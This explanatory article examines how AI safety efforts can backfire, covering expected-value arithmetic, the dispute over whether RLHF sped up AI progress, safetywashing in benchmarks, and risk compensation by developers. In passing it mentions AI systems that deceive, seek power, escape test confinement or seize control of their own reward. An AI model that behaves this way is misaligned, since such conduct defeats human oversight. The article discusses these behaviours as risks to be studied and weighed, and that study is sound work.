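# Sign Uncertainty and Backfire Risk in Efforts to Reduce AI Catastrophe

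## How an effort to reduce risk can have negative expected value

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and campaigning that aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. One feared catastrophe is a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. Another is a concentration of power, in which so few people or organizations control advanced AI that others can no longer check their power. People in the field test AI systems for dangerous abilities, look for ways to make them behave as intended, draft laws and warn the public. Any of this work can backfire, meaning that it raises the risk it was meant to lower or causes a different harm that outweighs the reduction.

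The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a well-documented case of a medical treatment backfiring. Doctors tried to prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythm in people who had survived a heart attack. They gave 755 patients drugs to suppress premature heartbeats and gave 743 a placebo. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026), the trial ended early, after a mean of ten months, because patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the placebo group's risk of death. Without the placebo group, the harm would have been hard to see, since some of these patients would have died anyway. A less certain case comes from crime prevention, where "Scared Straight" programmes bring young offenders face to face with inmates of high-security prisons. These visits may make reoffending more likely, according to the review *Juvenile delinquency, welfare, justice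 and therapeutic interventions*.

AI safety projects have no control group, so judging whether one helps or harms mostly means arguing about probabilities. This requires a few concepts from decision theory.

### Expected value and the counterfactual

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. A ticket with a 10% chance of paying $100 has an expected value of $10. An action has negative expected value if it was a poor bet from the start, given what people could have known. An action with positive expected value can still backfire, because backfiring depends on how the action turns out.

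An action's value depends on its counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without it. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a first-year medical student who gives first aid to an injured pedestrian. The student seems to be helping, but a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance walks on after seeing that someone has taken charge. The patient ends up with worse care than if the student had stayed away. Similarly, a useful project does net harm if it draws money or staff away from a better one.

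Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action's expected effect is positive or negative, as distinct from not knowing how large it is. If a charity is unsure whether a programme will save a hundred lives or a thousand, a donor who doubles the budget will at worst get little for the money. But if the charity cannot tell whether the programme saves lives or causes deaths, doubling the budget may double the harm, because funding, like talent and effort, multiplies the effect whether it is good or bad.

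### The break-even probability

Suppose an action either succeeds and gains an amount G, or fails and loses an amount L, both measured against doing nothing. Call the chance of success p. The expected value is then

p × G − (1 − p) × L

and this is positive exactly when

p > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It is one half when the potential harm equals the potential gain, and two thirds when the harm is twice the gain.

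Doctors have long used the same rule. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. Their model, as described in *The threshold model revisited*, compares the expected results of treating the patient and leaving the patient alone, so it includes the counterfactual. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which is equivalent to the formula above. When the benefit is nine times the harm, treatment makes sense at any probability of disease above 10%. Its benefit and harm figures come from the clinical literature. No such literature exists for most work on AI catastrophe, so a funder has to guess at all three of G, L and p.

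A project might lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points if it goes well and raise it by the same amount if it goes badly. If it has a 55% chance of going well, the expected reduction is 0.55 × 0.01 − 0.45 × 0.01, or 0.001 percentage points, which is a tenth of what its backers intended. If the chance is 51%, the expected reduction is a fiftieth of what they intended. The table gives the expected reduction for these and other odds, both when the possible harm equals the possible benefit and when it is twice as large.

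| Chance that the project helps | Expected reduction in risk if harm equals gain (percentage points) | Expected reduction in risk if harm is twice the gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.0050 |
| 51% | 0.0002 | −0.0047 |
| 55% | 0.0010 | −0.0035 |
| 60% | 0.0020 | −0.0020 |
| Two thirds | 0.0033 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.0060 | 0.0040 |

A fiftieth of a huge benefit may still be large. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, reducing its probability by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives in expectation, and a fiftieth of that is 16,000. Few charities can hope to save that many lives with one project.

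The answer depends on a very small difference in the estimated probability of success. An error of two points, from 49% to 51%, turns an expected loss of 16,000 lives into an expected gain of the same size. Nobody could settle such a difference by observation, because estimating a success rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 9,600 independent cases with known outcomes. The calculation also assumes that failure would do as much harm as success would do good. If failure would do even 5% more harm, the break-even probability rises above 51%.

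Most projects will probably do neither good nor harm. A high chance of making no difference shrinks a project's expected value but doesn't make it negative. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of helping, a 1% chance of doing equal harm and a 97% chance of making no difference. Its expected value is small but positive, because it is twice as likely to help as to harm. The most likely result is wasted effort, as in 80,000 Hours' example of a novelist whose book nobody publishes, who loses some time but leaves the world otherwise unchanged.

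A safety technique can have a harmful side effect and still reduce risk overall. If it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.010 points but also speeds up AI development in a way that adds 0.002, the net effect is a reduction of 0.008. If the speed-up added 0.012 instead, the technique would backfire. To show that some safety work is harmful overall, a critic therefore has to show that its harmful side effects are larger than its benefits.

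### Odds close to even

The best-known estimate of these odds comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and later joined the AI company Anthropic. In an October 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, host Rob Wiblin asked whether a well-defined safety project could now be 60% likely to do good, or whether the odds were more like 51/49. Karnofsky put them at "worse than 51/49". He expected the figure to move closer to 50% as people discovered more considerations, but to stay slightly above it.

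He still works on AI safety and thinks it is probably the most important cause. He reasons, as in the arithmetic above, that slightly favourable odds on what may be the most important event in human history are worth taking. But he also said that sign uncertainty keeps him from ranking AI orders of magnitude above other causes, and that he has to live with the possibility that his own impact will be negative.

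No data support the figure, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a measurement. Brinkman's *Why even experts don't know what to do about AI risk* paraphrases it as a 49% chance that Karnofsky's actions are making things worse, which is more exact than anything Karnofsky said. Wiblin said in the interview that most safety work very likely will not matter in the end, so the odds make more sense if they cover only the work that does. Karnofsky also has a personal stake in the question. His wife co-founded Anthropic, and if everyone's odds are close to even, a job at an AI company looks less objectionable than its critics suppose. But he has spent years choosing which projects to fund, which gave him a strong reason to claim better odds for them than he did.

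The odds depend heavily on how far ahead one looks. Wiblin thought 60/40 was fair for some technical work if people judged it twenty to fifty years from now, and Karnofsky agreed that such confidence is more reasonable for smaller aims. His "worse than 51/49" estimate was for efforts to improve the next several billion years. By that standard, he said, even handing out bed nets against malaria is very close to 50/50.

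Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, uses an imaginary argument about seat belts to show how an effort to reduce risk could do more harm than good. Safer belts prevent deaths, but the survivors eat meat, so more farm animals suffer. Safer cars also lead to more driving and more parking lots, and paving land means that fewer wild animals live short, painful lives. But more driving also warms the climate, which may make politics less stable. Each new consideration reverses the verdict, and nobody knows how many more there are. Other actions are easier to judge, such as Tomasik's example of starting fights with strangers in the street, which nearly every consideration counts against. Some philosophers conclude that no single probability is justified for long-run effects, either because the evidence supports only a range (imprecise probabilities) or because people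 have not conceived of many of the consequences (unawareness).

Even if each project is only slightly more likely to help than harm, the field as a whole can have better odds. Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all safety work at once would be only 51% likely to help, and Karnofsky agreed that it would do better, because noise falls as the sample grows. If a hundred independent projects each have a 51% chance of helping and equal stakes, the chance that more of them help than harm is about 54%. With ten thousand projects, it is about 98%. But projects that share a mistaken assumption are not independent. They will fail together, and adding more of them makes the failure bigger. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, puts the chance that the field has done more good than harm so far at "maybe 60%", and adds that new evidence could easily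 change this guess.

### Why the sign is hard to know for AI

People working on AI safety often cannot ignore sign uncertainty, even if they consider only effects over the next few decades, whereas a charity that distributes bed nets mostly can over that period.

One reason is that reducing one of the main risks can increase another. In *Quotes*, Anthony DiGiovanni's collection of recent remarks on backfire, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains that some people who fear loss of control want only a few AI developers because a small group can coordinate more easily and is easier for governments to regulate. But this also leaves a very powerful technology in very few hands. Wiblin adds that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from one in a thousand to one in two.

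People who agree about the effects of an intervention can still disagree about whether it reduces risk overall, because they start from different estimates of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging the leading AI projects would cut the chance of losing control by a fifth and add one percentage point to the chance that a small group seizes power, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. For someone who starts from a 50% chance of losing control, the merger removes ten points of risk and adds one, so it reduces risk overall. For someone who starts from 0.1%, it removes 0.02 points and adds one, so it increases risk overall.

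An effort to reduce risk can also backfire because of how other people react to it. Karnofsky's example is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. He chose it because it seems so plainly good. A promising result might draw researchers away from an approach that would have worked better, or persuade a company that the problem is closer to solved than it is. Wiblin suggested that it might also give some group the reliable tool it needs to seize power. Karnofsky said that for most aims in AI policy, some coalition wants the exact opposite, unlike in global health, where almost everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable disease. He did not think it was safe even to give a government more options, since nobody knows who will hold office when they are used.

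People trying to prevent an AI catastrophe also lack feedback on whether their work helps. Researchers in the heart trial could count deaths within a year, but a catastrophe that ends human control of the future happens once, and no one can use the result to correct the policy that led to it. In the meantime, people rely on substitutes such as citations, test scores, funding and laws passed. Brinkman uses the term "hidden failure" for a project that has users, citations and money but achieves nothing or makes matters worse. Karnofsky points out that much technical safety work now has clear goals, so researchers can tell whether they have met them. That is progress, but meeting those goals doesn't show that the work reduces the risk of catastrophe. The heart trial targeted premature heartbeats as a substitute for deaths, and success by that measure would not have saved the patients. 80,000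 Hours considers policy and strategy for advanced AI perhaps the riskiest area it recommends, partly because success there is so hard to measure.

Safety research can speed up the technology it studies, and developers may take larger risks when their systems are safer. Public warnings can attract new competitors or provoke organised opposition. A developer that holds back may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Rules strict enough to restrain every developer may leave AI under the control of a few. A safety test can also do damage if the system under test escapes its confinement, or if attackers learn what to try from the published results.

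## Safety research that speeds up AI capabilities

A capabilities externality is progress in what AI systems can do as a side effect of safety work. The concern is that a safety method would make an AI system follow its users' wishes more reliably, so more people would pay for it. The revenue would attract investment, which developers would spend on computing power and researchers. Dangerous capabilities would then arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them.

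The early steps of this argument are plausible. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that sometimes injured children, however well it cleaned, and a researcher who fixed that fault would create a market for it. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), alignment problems may hold back capabilities, because developers cannot make good use of systems they cannot control. Kahn (2025) also reported in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that the company's focus on safety was helping it win business customers.

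The loss of time matters because safety researchers learn from current AI systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if progress doubles in speed, researchers can use each generation for only half as long before the next replaces it. They also cannot count on making up the lost time by working faster. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because safety is harder to measure.

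It is difficult to estimate how much sooner the dangerous systems arrive, because extra spending speeds up progress at a diminishing rate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the pace of progress at a given level of technology as proportional to the square root of research computing power, so developers would have to quadruple their computing power to double the pace. The square root is an assumption, but it offers a rough way to convert extra spending into the number of days by which it brings those systems forward.

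### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This makes it fluent but not especially helpful. It may answer a question with more questions, because its training text contains many lists of questions. RLHF then trains it to give answers that people like.

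People compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual version, the scores predict how likely a person is to prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance is 73%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this tends to produce strange answers that score well but that nobody would like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and maximise

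average score − β × distance from the original model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A simpler alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model just imitates examples of good answers. Much of the argument about RLHF is about how much worse that alternative would have been.

Paul Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. He meant it as a first step, since people cannot reliably rate work they don't understand. He hoped to address this problem with more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Those methods also need a model that can learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought even the basic version was impractical.

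### The dispute over RLHF

In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, Christiano defended this work against the charge that it had done more harm than good. He argued that RLHF still mattered little to AI companies' revenue and that imitation worked nearly as well. He also thought companies would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He expected safety researchers' accidental contributions to be a small part of the field's progress, because they were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up.

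Christiano added that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, meaning unused potential that allows a sudden jump in capability when a constraint disappears. People would have underestimated language models for longer and invested less, then increased spending faster, from a lower base, once they noticed their mistake. He expected most useful safety work to happen on systems that were close to being dangerous, so he thought slow early progress followed by a rush would be worse for safety. In his view, these effects would cancel most of the benefit of the delay. The same argument comes up in debates about pausing AI.

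Christiano also made what he called a wild guess about his own effect on AI progress. He thought he might be among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten. He estimated that he contributed a few tenths of a percent of progress over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps "a few days". The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

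Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, found this hard to reconcile with the effects of ChatGPT's recent release. He thought RLHF was almost the only real difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020. He put ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He also doubted that RLHF would have been developed anyway, since only OpenAI and Anthropic had built their own RLHF systems, and many of the same people had worked at both. He remembered people defending RLHF research by arguing that nobody else was likely to do it.

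Christiano credited ChatGPT's success mostly to factors other than RLHF. OpenAI had trained it for conversation and made it easy for anyone to use, at a time when few outsiders realised how good language models had become. He thought they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared. OpenAI had also released two similar models, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF, and the comparisons he had seen showed only modest differences.

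Neither man had good evidence on this point. The two OpenAI models may have differed in their training data as well as their training method. Habryka argued that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable, citing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was notorious for its hostility to users in February 2023. But the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was only an outsider's guess. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

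Their estimates were closer than their rhetoric suggested. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that. He thought such an increase might bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. He guessed that the new money had three to five times as much effect as ordinary AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. He was also worried about race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to sacrifice safety for speed.

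The square-root rule from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* allows a rough check of Habryka's estimate. If research computing power rose by 2% to 5% for one year, progress that year would be about 1% to 2.5% faster, a gain of four to nine days. Counting the $10 billion three to five times raises the gain to between eleven days and six weeks. A gain of eight weeks or more would require the extra investment to last beyond the first year or attract further investment. That is quite possible in a race, but Habryka's estimate then depends more on how competitors behave than on the $10 billion.

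These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF was only partly responsible for that release. Habryka attributed at least half of the effect to RLHF, or four to eight weeks on his figures. Christiano would have attributed much less to it.

Another critic argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that the main effect of most research is to make things happen sooner. This is right, but it applies to the benefits as well as the harm. If RLHF arrived a year early, the world gained an extra year of both its safety benefits and its commercial use, so its defenders cannot dismiss the harm as inevitable and still claim the whole benefit. Christiano also conceded that the early start had helped less than he hoped. He had expected methods like debate to start working on fairly small language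 models, but underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about a hundred.

Reinforcement learning has since become far more important. From 2024, OpenAI and its rivals used it to train models that reason at length before they answer. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning, was convinced that scaling it up would lead to AGI, according to the podcast listing *Anthropic's Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang*. This makes Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well look wrong as a long-term forecast. It doesn't prove Habryka right, because the newer models learn largely from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, which don't require people to say which answer they prefer. RLHF probably gave companies useful software and experience. But they stood to gain so much from reinforcement learning that they would surely have tried it without help from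 safety researchers, though no one knows how much later.

### Scaling language models inside a safety team

During the same exchange, Christiano said that safety researchers' involvement in training large language models was a better case against them than their work on RLHF. Several of the people involved later founded Anthropic. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation the company published, chief executive Dario Amodei said that "the whole reason" for scaling the models up was that they weren't smart enough for RLHF. Another founder added that the scaling work took place within the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. He said the team thought forecasting AI trends would help people take the team and safety seriously, and Amodei agreed.

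In 2019, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, members of the future founding team developed scaling laws, which showed that AI systems became predictably smarter as their size and training data increased. The team then led the effort to train GPT-3, which it justified partly by these results. Safety researchers can use scaling laws to help predict when a capability will arrive, but investors can also use them to estimate what a bigger budget will buy.

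The group can hardly have been surprised that its work advanced capabilities. In an interview with Fortune (2023), Amodei said its members were among the first to believe that models would keep improving, almost without end, with more computing power. They also believed that scaling alone was not enough.

The founders are describing their own work years later and have some reason to emphasise their concern for safety. "The whole reason" also cannot be true of OpenAI as a company. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind these models, and Alec Radford at OpenAI showed how to pre-train it on text, and neither project had anything to do with alignment. Ilya Sutskever, not Amodei, was officially in charge of scaling the models. Still, the founders' account is evidence of a larger externality than RLHF's. Google had at first chosen not to scale up its language models aggressively,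 so OpenAI's rivals might have taken a while to reach the same scale. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the safety team brought GPT-3 forward by six months. AGI would not have come forward by as much, because later progress also depended on chips, money and other discoveries. But even a fifth of that speedup would exceed Christiano's highest estimate for ChatGPT.

### Safety tests that measure capabilities

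Some research counts as safety work only because it improves scores on a safety benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined how many of these benchmarks measure anything besides general ability.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering areas such as general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, and each model's position on it became its capabilities score. They then used Spearman correlation to compare the models' ranking by capabilities score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100% for identical rankings, zero for unrelated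 ones and −100% for opposite ones.

The table shows some of the results. Every benchmark is scored so that higher means safer. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated correlations under 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Human oversight of AI on long texts | 88.8% |
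| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Human oversight of AI on expert science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Fair treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in games | −49.9% |
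| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely correlated with capabilities. A company can raise its score on those by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety. The study's term for this is safetywashing. Sometimes the correlation depends on the choice of metric. For calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, a common metric called the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

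None of this shows that safety research speeds up capabilities. Safety researchers cause a capabilities externality only if their methods make models more capable, and the study compared models rather than methods. If larger models do better on a safety test, researchers working on that problem may instead be wasting their time, because scaling will solve it. A commenter, shash42, responded to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study, that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety work, so capability and safety could rise together even if neither affects the other. The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations do not establish a causal link and may not hold for future models, but thought them a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models grow. To detect an externality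 directly, researchers would have to apply a safety method to one model and measure its safety and general ability before and after.

Later studies suggest that safety scores correlate less strongly with capability than the 2024 results imply, at least on newer kinds of test. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and users' ratings of its general quality. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that safety and capability improve only partly together. Training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by more than general scaling would predict.

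A safety benchmark's correlation with capability can depend heavily on how the benchmark is scored. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents have done. Its correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.71 when they gave equal credit for recognising safe and unsafe behaviour, but only 0.16 when they counted just the safe cases. The safe-only correlation had been 0.85 with the first nine models. Such a large change is reason for caution about any correlation from a few dozen models, including those in the 2024 study.

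A benchmark can have a low correlation with capability and still fail to measure safety. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. One bias benchmark agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

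### Publishing interpretability research and capability evaluations

Interpretability researchers try to work out how neural networks compute their answers. Amodei argues that AI systems could learn to deceive people or seek power during training, and that nobody has yet caught a model "red-handed" in such thoughts. Good interpretability tools might make that possible, but an engineer who understands how a system works may also see how to improve it.

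Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan weighed these effects in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. They thought the risk would probably grow as the field succeeded, because tools that give more insight are more useful for both safety and capabilities. They also expected a few findings to account for most of the impact. If so, a researcher who has published five minor results without causing harm has learned little about whether it is safe to publish a major one.

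Capabilities researchers have clearly used this work in one case. A December 2022 paper on a new model design, H3, drew on Anthropic's study of induction heads, which are parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. In a standard language model, doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation needed for attention, the process that relates each word to the others. With H3, the computation only slightly more than doubles. A later design, Hyena, built on H3. Hobbhahn and Chan report that the teams behind two capability papers confirmed that the induction heads study was a core motivation.

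Chan nevertheless knew of no interpretability finding that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks lose their advantage as models grow, so a promising paper is weak evidence of acceleration. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, however, credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, the family that includes H3, and says that a 2013 interpretability method led to a record-setting image classifier. But *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* suggests that the fastest route to more powerful AI will probably continue to reveal little about how it works. Overall, interpretability research seems to have helped advance capabilities, but only slightly so far.

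Researchers still disagree about how to handle safety research that could also advance capabilities. One critic argued that most interpretability findings will be used to advance capabilities, because alignment is harder and has fewer people working on it. One reply was that the number of people who could use a result matters less than how badly they need it. Easy problems usually have many solutions, so if developers already have plenty of ways to improve their models, one more adds little, whereas alignment researchers who have no workable method would gain a great deal from their first. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, considered the choice of research topic more important than the decision to publish, and thought that worrying about every indirect effect would paralyse a field that needs to grow. Lucius Bushnaq expected that understanding models well enough to detect deception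 would bring massive gains in capability, and wanted researchers to set up trusted ways of sharing results privately before they needed them. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended showing potentially dangerous findings to a few trusted people first and publishing low-risk work widely.

By 2026 at least one company, Goodfire, was deliberately using interpretability to improve models. It wants to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, two Goodfire researchers discussed an early method that combines signals from inside a model with reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Reducing hallucinations makes a model more truthful and also easier to sell. Critics in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* worried that training a model against an interpretability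 tool eventually makes the tool less reliable. One defender replied that the research could turn out to be very useful for safety, and that neither the benefit nor the harm was imminent because such methods would be very inconvenient to fit into the training of today's largest models.

Evaluations of what AI systems can do raise a similar problem. Governments and companies need them in order to know when a system is becoming dangerous, but a published test also gives developers a target to compete on. GPQA, for example, is a set of difficult science questions written partly for experiments on how people could get truthful answers from AI systems that know more than they do. The Safetywashing study classed it as a capability test in practice, and two years later Wang and colleagues used it simply to measure capability. This shows that the test's role changed, but not that it made any model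 more capable, since developers had many other difficult tests to aim at.

Experiments that recreate dangerous behaviour may speed up capabilities more directly. Suppose researchers want to study an AI that behaves well until it can seize control of its own reward. If their first model never tries, they might reward it for exploring its surroundings until it learns enough to succeed. They would then have a better example of the danger, and possibly a better way to train capable agents. A critic of Christiano's research plans raised this scenario in 2023. Christiano answered that researchers can study such behaviour without inventing new abilities, by giving a weak system the same motive and a weak overseer.

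### Days of acceleration against risk reduced

To decide whether a piece of safety research reduces risk overall, one has to put its benefits and its acceleration in the same units. Suppose it brings dangerous AI forward by d days, each lost day of preparation adds h percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, and the research itself removes s points. It reduces risk overall when

s > h × d.

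The table applies this to the estimates from the RLHF dispute. Nobody knows the value of a year of preparation, so the table uses an invented figure. It treats "a few days" as four days.

| Estimate | Days of acceleration | Reduction needed if a year of preparation is worth 1 percentage point | Reduction needed if it is worth 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, for his own work | 4 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
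| Christiano, for the release of ChatGPT | 7 to 28 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.10 to 0.38 |
| Habryka, for the release of ChatGPT | 56 to 112 | 0.15 to 0.31 | 0.77 to 1.53 |

If a year of acceleration adds one point of risk, less than four days of it would cancel the benefit of a project that removes 0.01 points, like the one in the earlier arithmetic. If a year adds five points, about 18 hours would. Research that influences a major product could plausibly exceed those limits, but most interpretability papers probably don't bring anything forward by even an hour.

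The value of a day also changes over time. Christiano thought that losing a week in 2018 did little harm because few people were working to reduce the risk. Losing a week when nearly dangerous systems are available to study would do much more harm. If he is right about overhang, faster progress early on means slower progress later, and d should include only the days that are never recovered. He also thought it plausible that getting ChatGPT earlier was good because it alerted people sooner, in which case h would be negative for that period. Like d, s has to be a counterfactual effect. If companies would have developed RLHF two years later anyway, s should include only the benefit of having it two years earlier. Christiano and Habryka both estimated the number of days lost, but neither estimated how much risk RLHF removed.

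## Safety improvements that lead developers to take more risk

A safety technique can backfire without speeding up AI if developers respond to it by building or releasing more dangerous systems. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation. For example, a driver wearing a seat belt may drive a little faster. According to Modeling Cooperation, a group that models competition between AI developers, such responses usually reduce the benefit of a safety device without eliminating it. The group thinks the effect could be worse in AI, because a company that takes more risk may beat its rivals.

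The direct effect of a safety advance is how much risk would fall if developers kept building the same systems. Developers may respond by building different systems, which also changes the risk. The net effect is the sum of these two changes.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can release either a cautious system or a bold one. The cautious system has a 40% chance of winning the market and a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The bold system has a 60% chance of winning and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The developer's payoff is

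100 × chance of winning − 200 × chance of disaster

so caution is worth 40 − 4 = 36 and boldness is worth 60 − 40 = 20. The developer chooses caution. Safety researchers then find a technique that divides both failure rates by the same number.

| Failure rates | Payoff from caution | Payoff from boldness | Developer's choice | Resulting risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 36 | 20 | Caution | 2% |
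| Halved | 38 | 40 | Boldness | 10% |
| Cut tenfold | 39.6 | 56 | Boldness | 2% |
| Cut twentyfold | 39.8 | 58 | Boldness | 1% |

Halving the failure rates would have reduced the risk from 2% to 1% if the developer had kept the cautious system. Instead, the developer switches to the bold system, and the risk rises to 10%. After a twentyfold cut in failure rates, the developer still chooses the bold system, but the risk falls to 1%. That is half the original risk, but ten times the risk of using the cautious system after the same cut.

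If a safety advance cuts the failure rates by less than a factor of 1.8, the developer has no reason to take more risk, and the advance delivers its full benefit. If it cuts them by a factor of between 1.8 and ten, the developer gains by being bolder, and overall risk rises. The advance reduces overall risk again only if the failure rates fall by a factor of more than ten.

A more reckless developer, one that counted a disaster as a loss of only 50, would have chosen the bold system from the start, so halving the failure rates would have cut the risk from 20% to 10%. The same advance therefore helps when the developer is reckless, even though it does harm when the developer is careful.

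The switch raises the careful developer's payoff from 36 to 40. If the developer bore all the harm from a disaster, nobody else would have much reason to object. But an AI catastrophe would fall mostly on people who gain little from one company beating another. If a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 to the public on the same scale, the switch raises the public's expected loss from 20 to 100.

### The safety-performance tradeoff model

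The example crudely simplifies a model that Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe present in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022). In their model, developers choose from a continuous range of systems. Each level of safety has a maximum performance, and developers can get more performance by accepting less safety. A safety advance makes systems with any given performance safer. Developers can then trade some of that added safety for more performance, and competition pushes them to do so.

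Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the app, imagines a breakthrough that lets companies align many of their systems with little loss of performance. Every company and government hears about it. Several years later, the systems companies deploy are just as risky as before, because each company has used the breakthrough to build something it would previously have considered too dangerous.

Whether safety advances lead companies to take more risk depends on how careful the companies were to begin with. Reckless companies may already be working at a performance boundary, where further gains are prohibitively expensive. They cannot easily convert extra safety into performance, so a safety advance reduces risk. Companies that are already fairly careful operate well short of the boundary and have more room to make that conversion. Small advances may encourage them to be reckless, and only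 the largest advances are sure to make the outcome safer.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) reaches a similar result for states racing to deploy risky technologies that matter for security. If competitors are not yet using the riskiest versions, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit of making those versions safer. A government that has held back an autonomous weapon because it might attack the wrong target may deploy it once engineers halve the error rate. How much risk a state will accept also depends on how hostile it is to its rival and how far behind it is. A state that trails a bitter enemy only slightly is more willing to take risks than one that has little chance of catching up.

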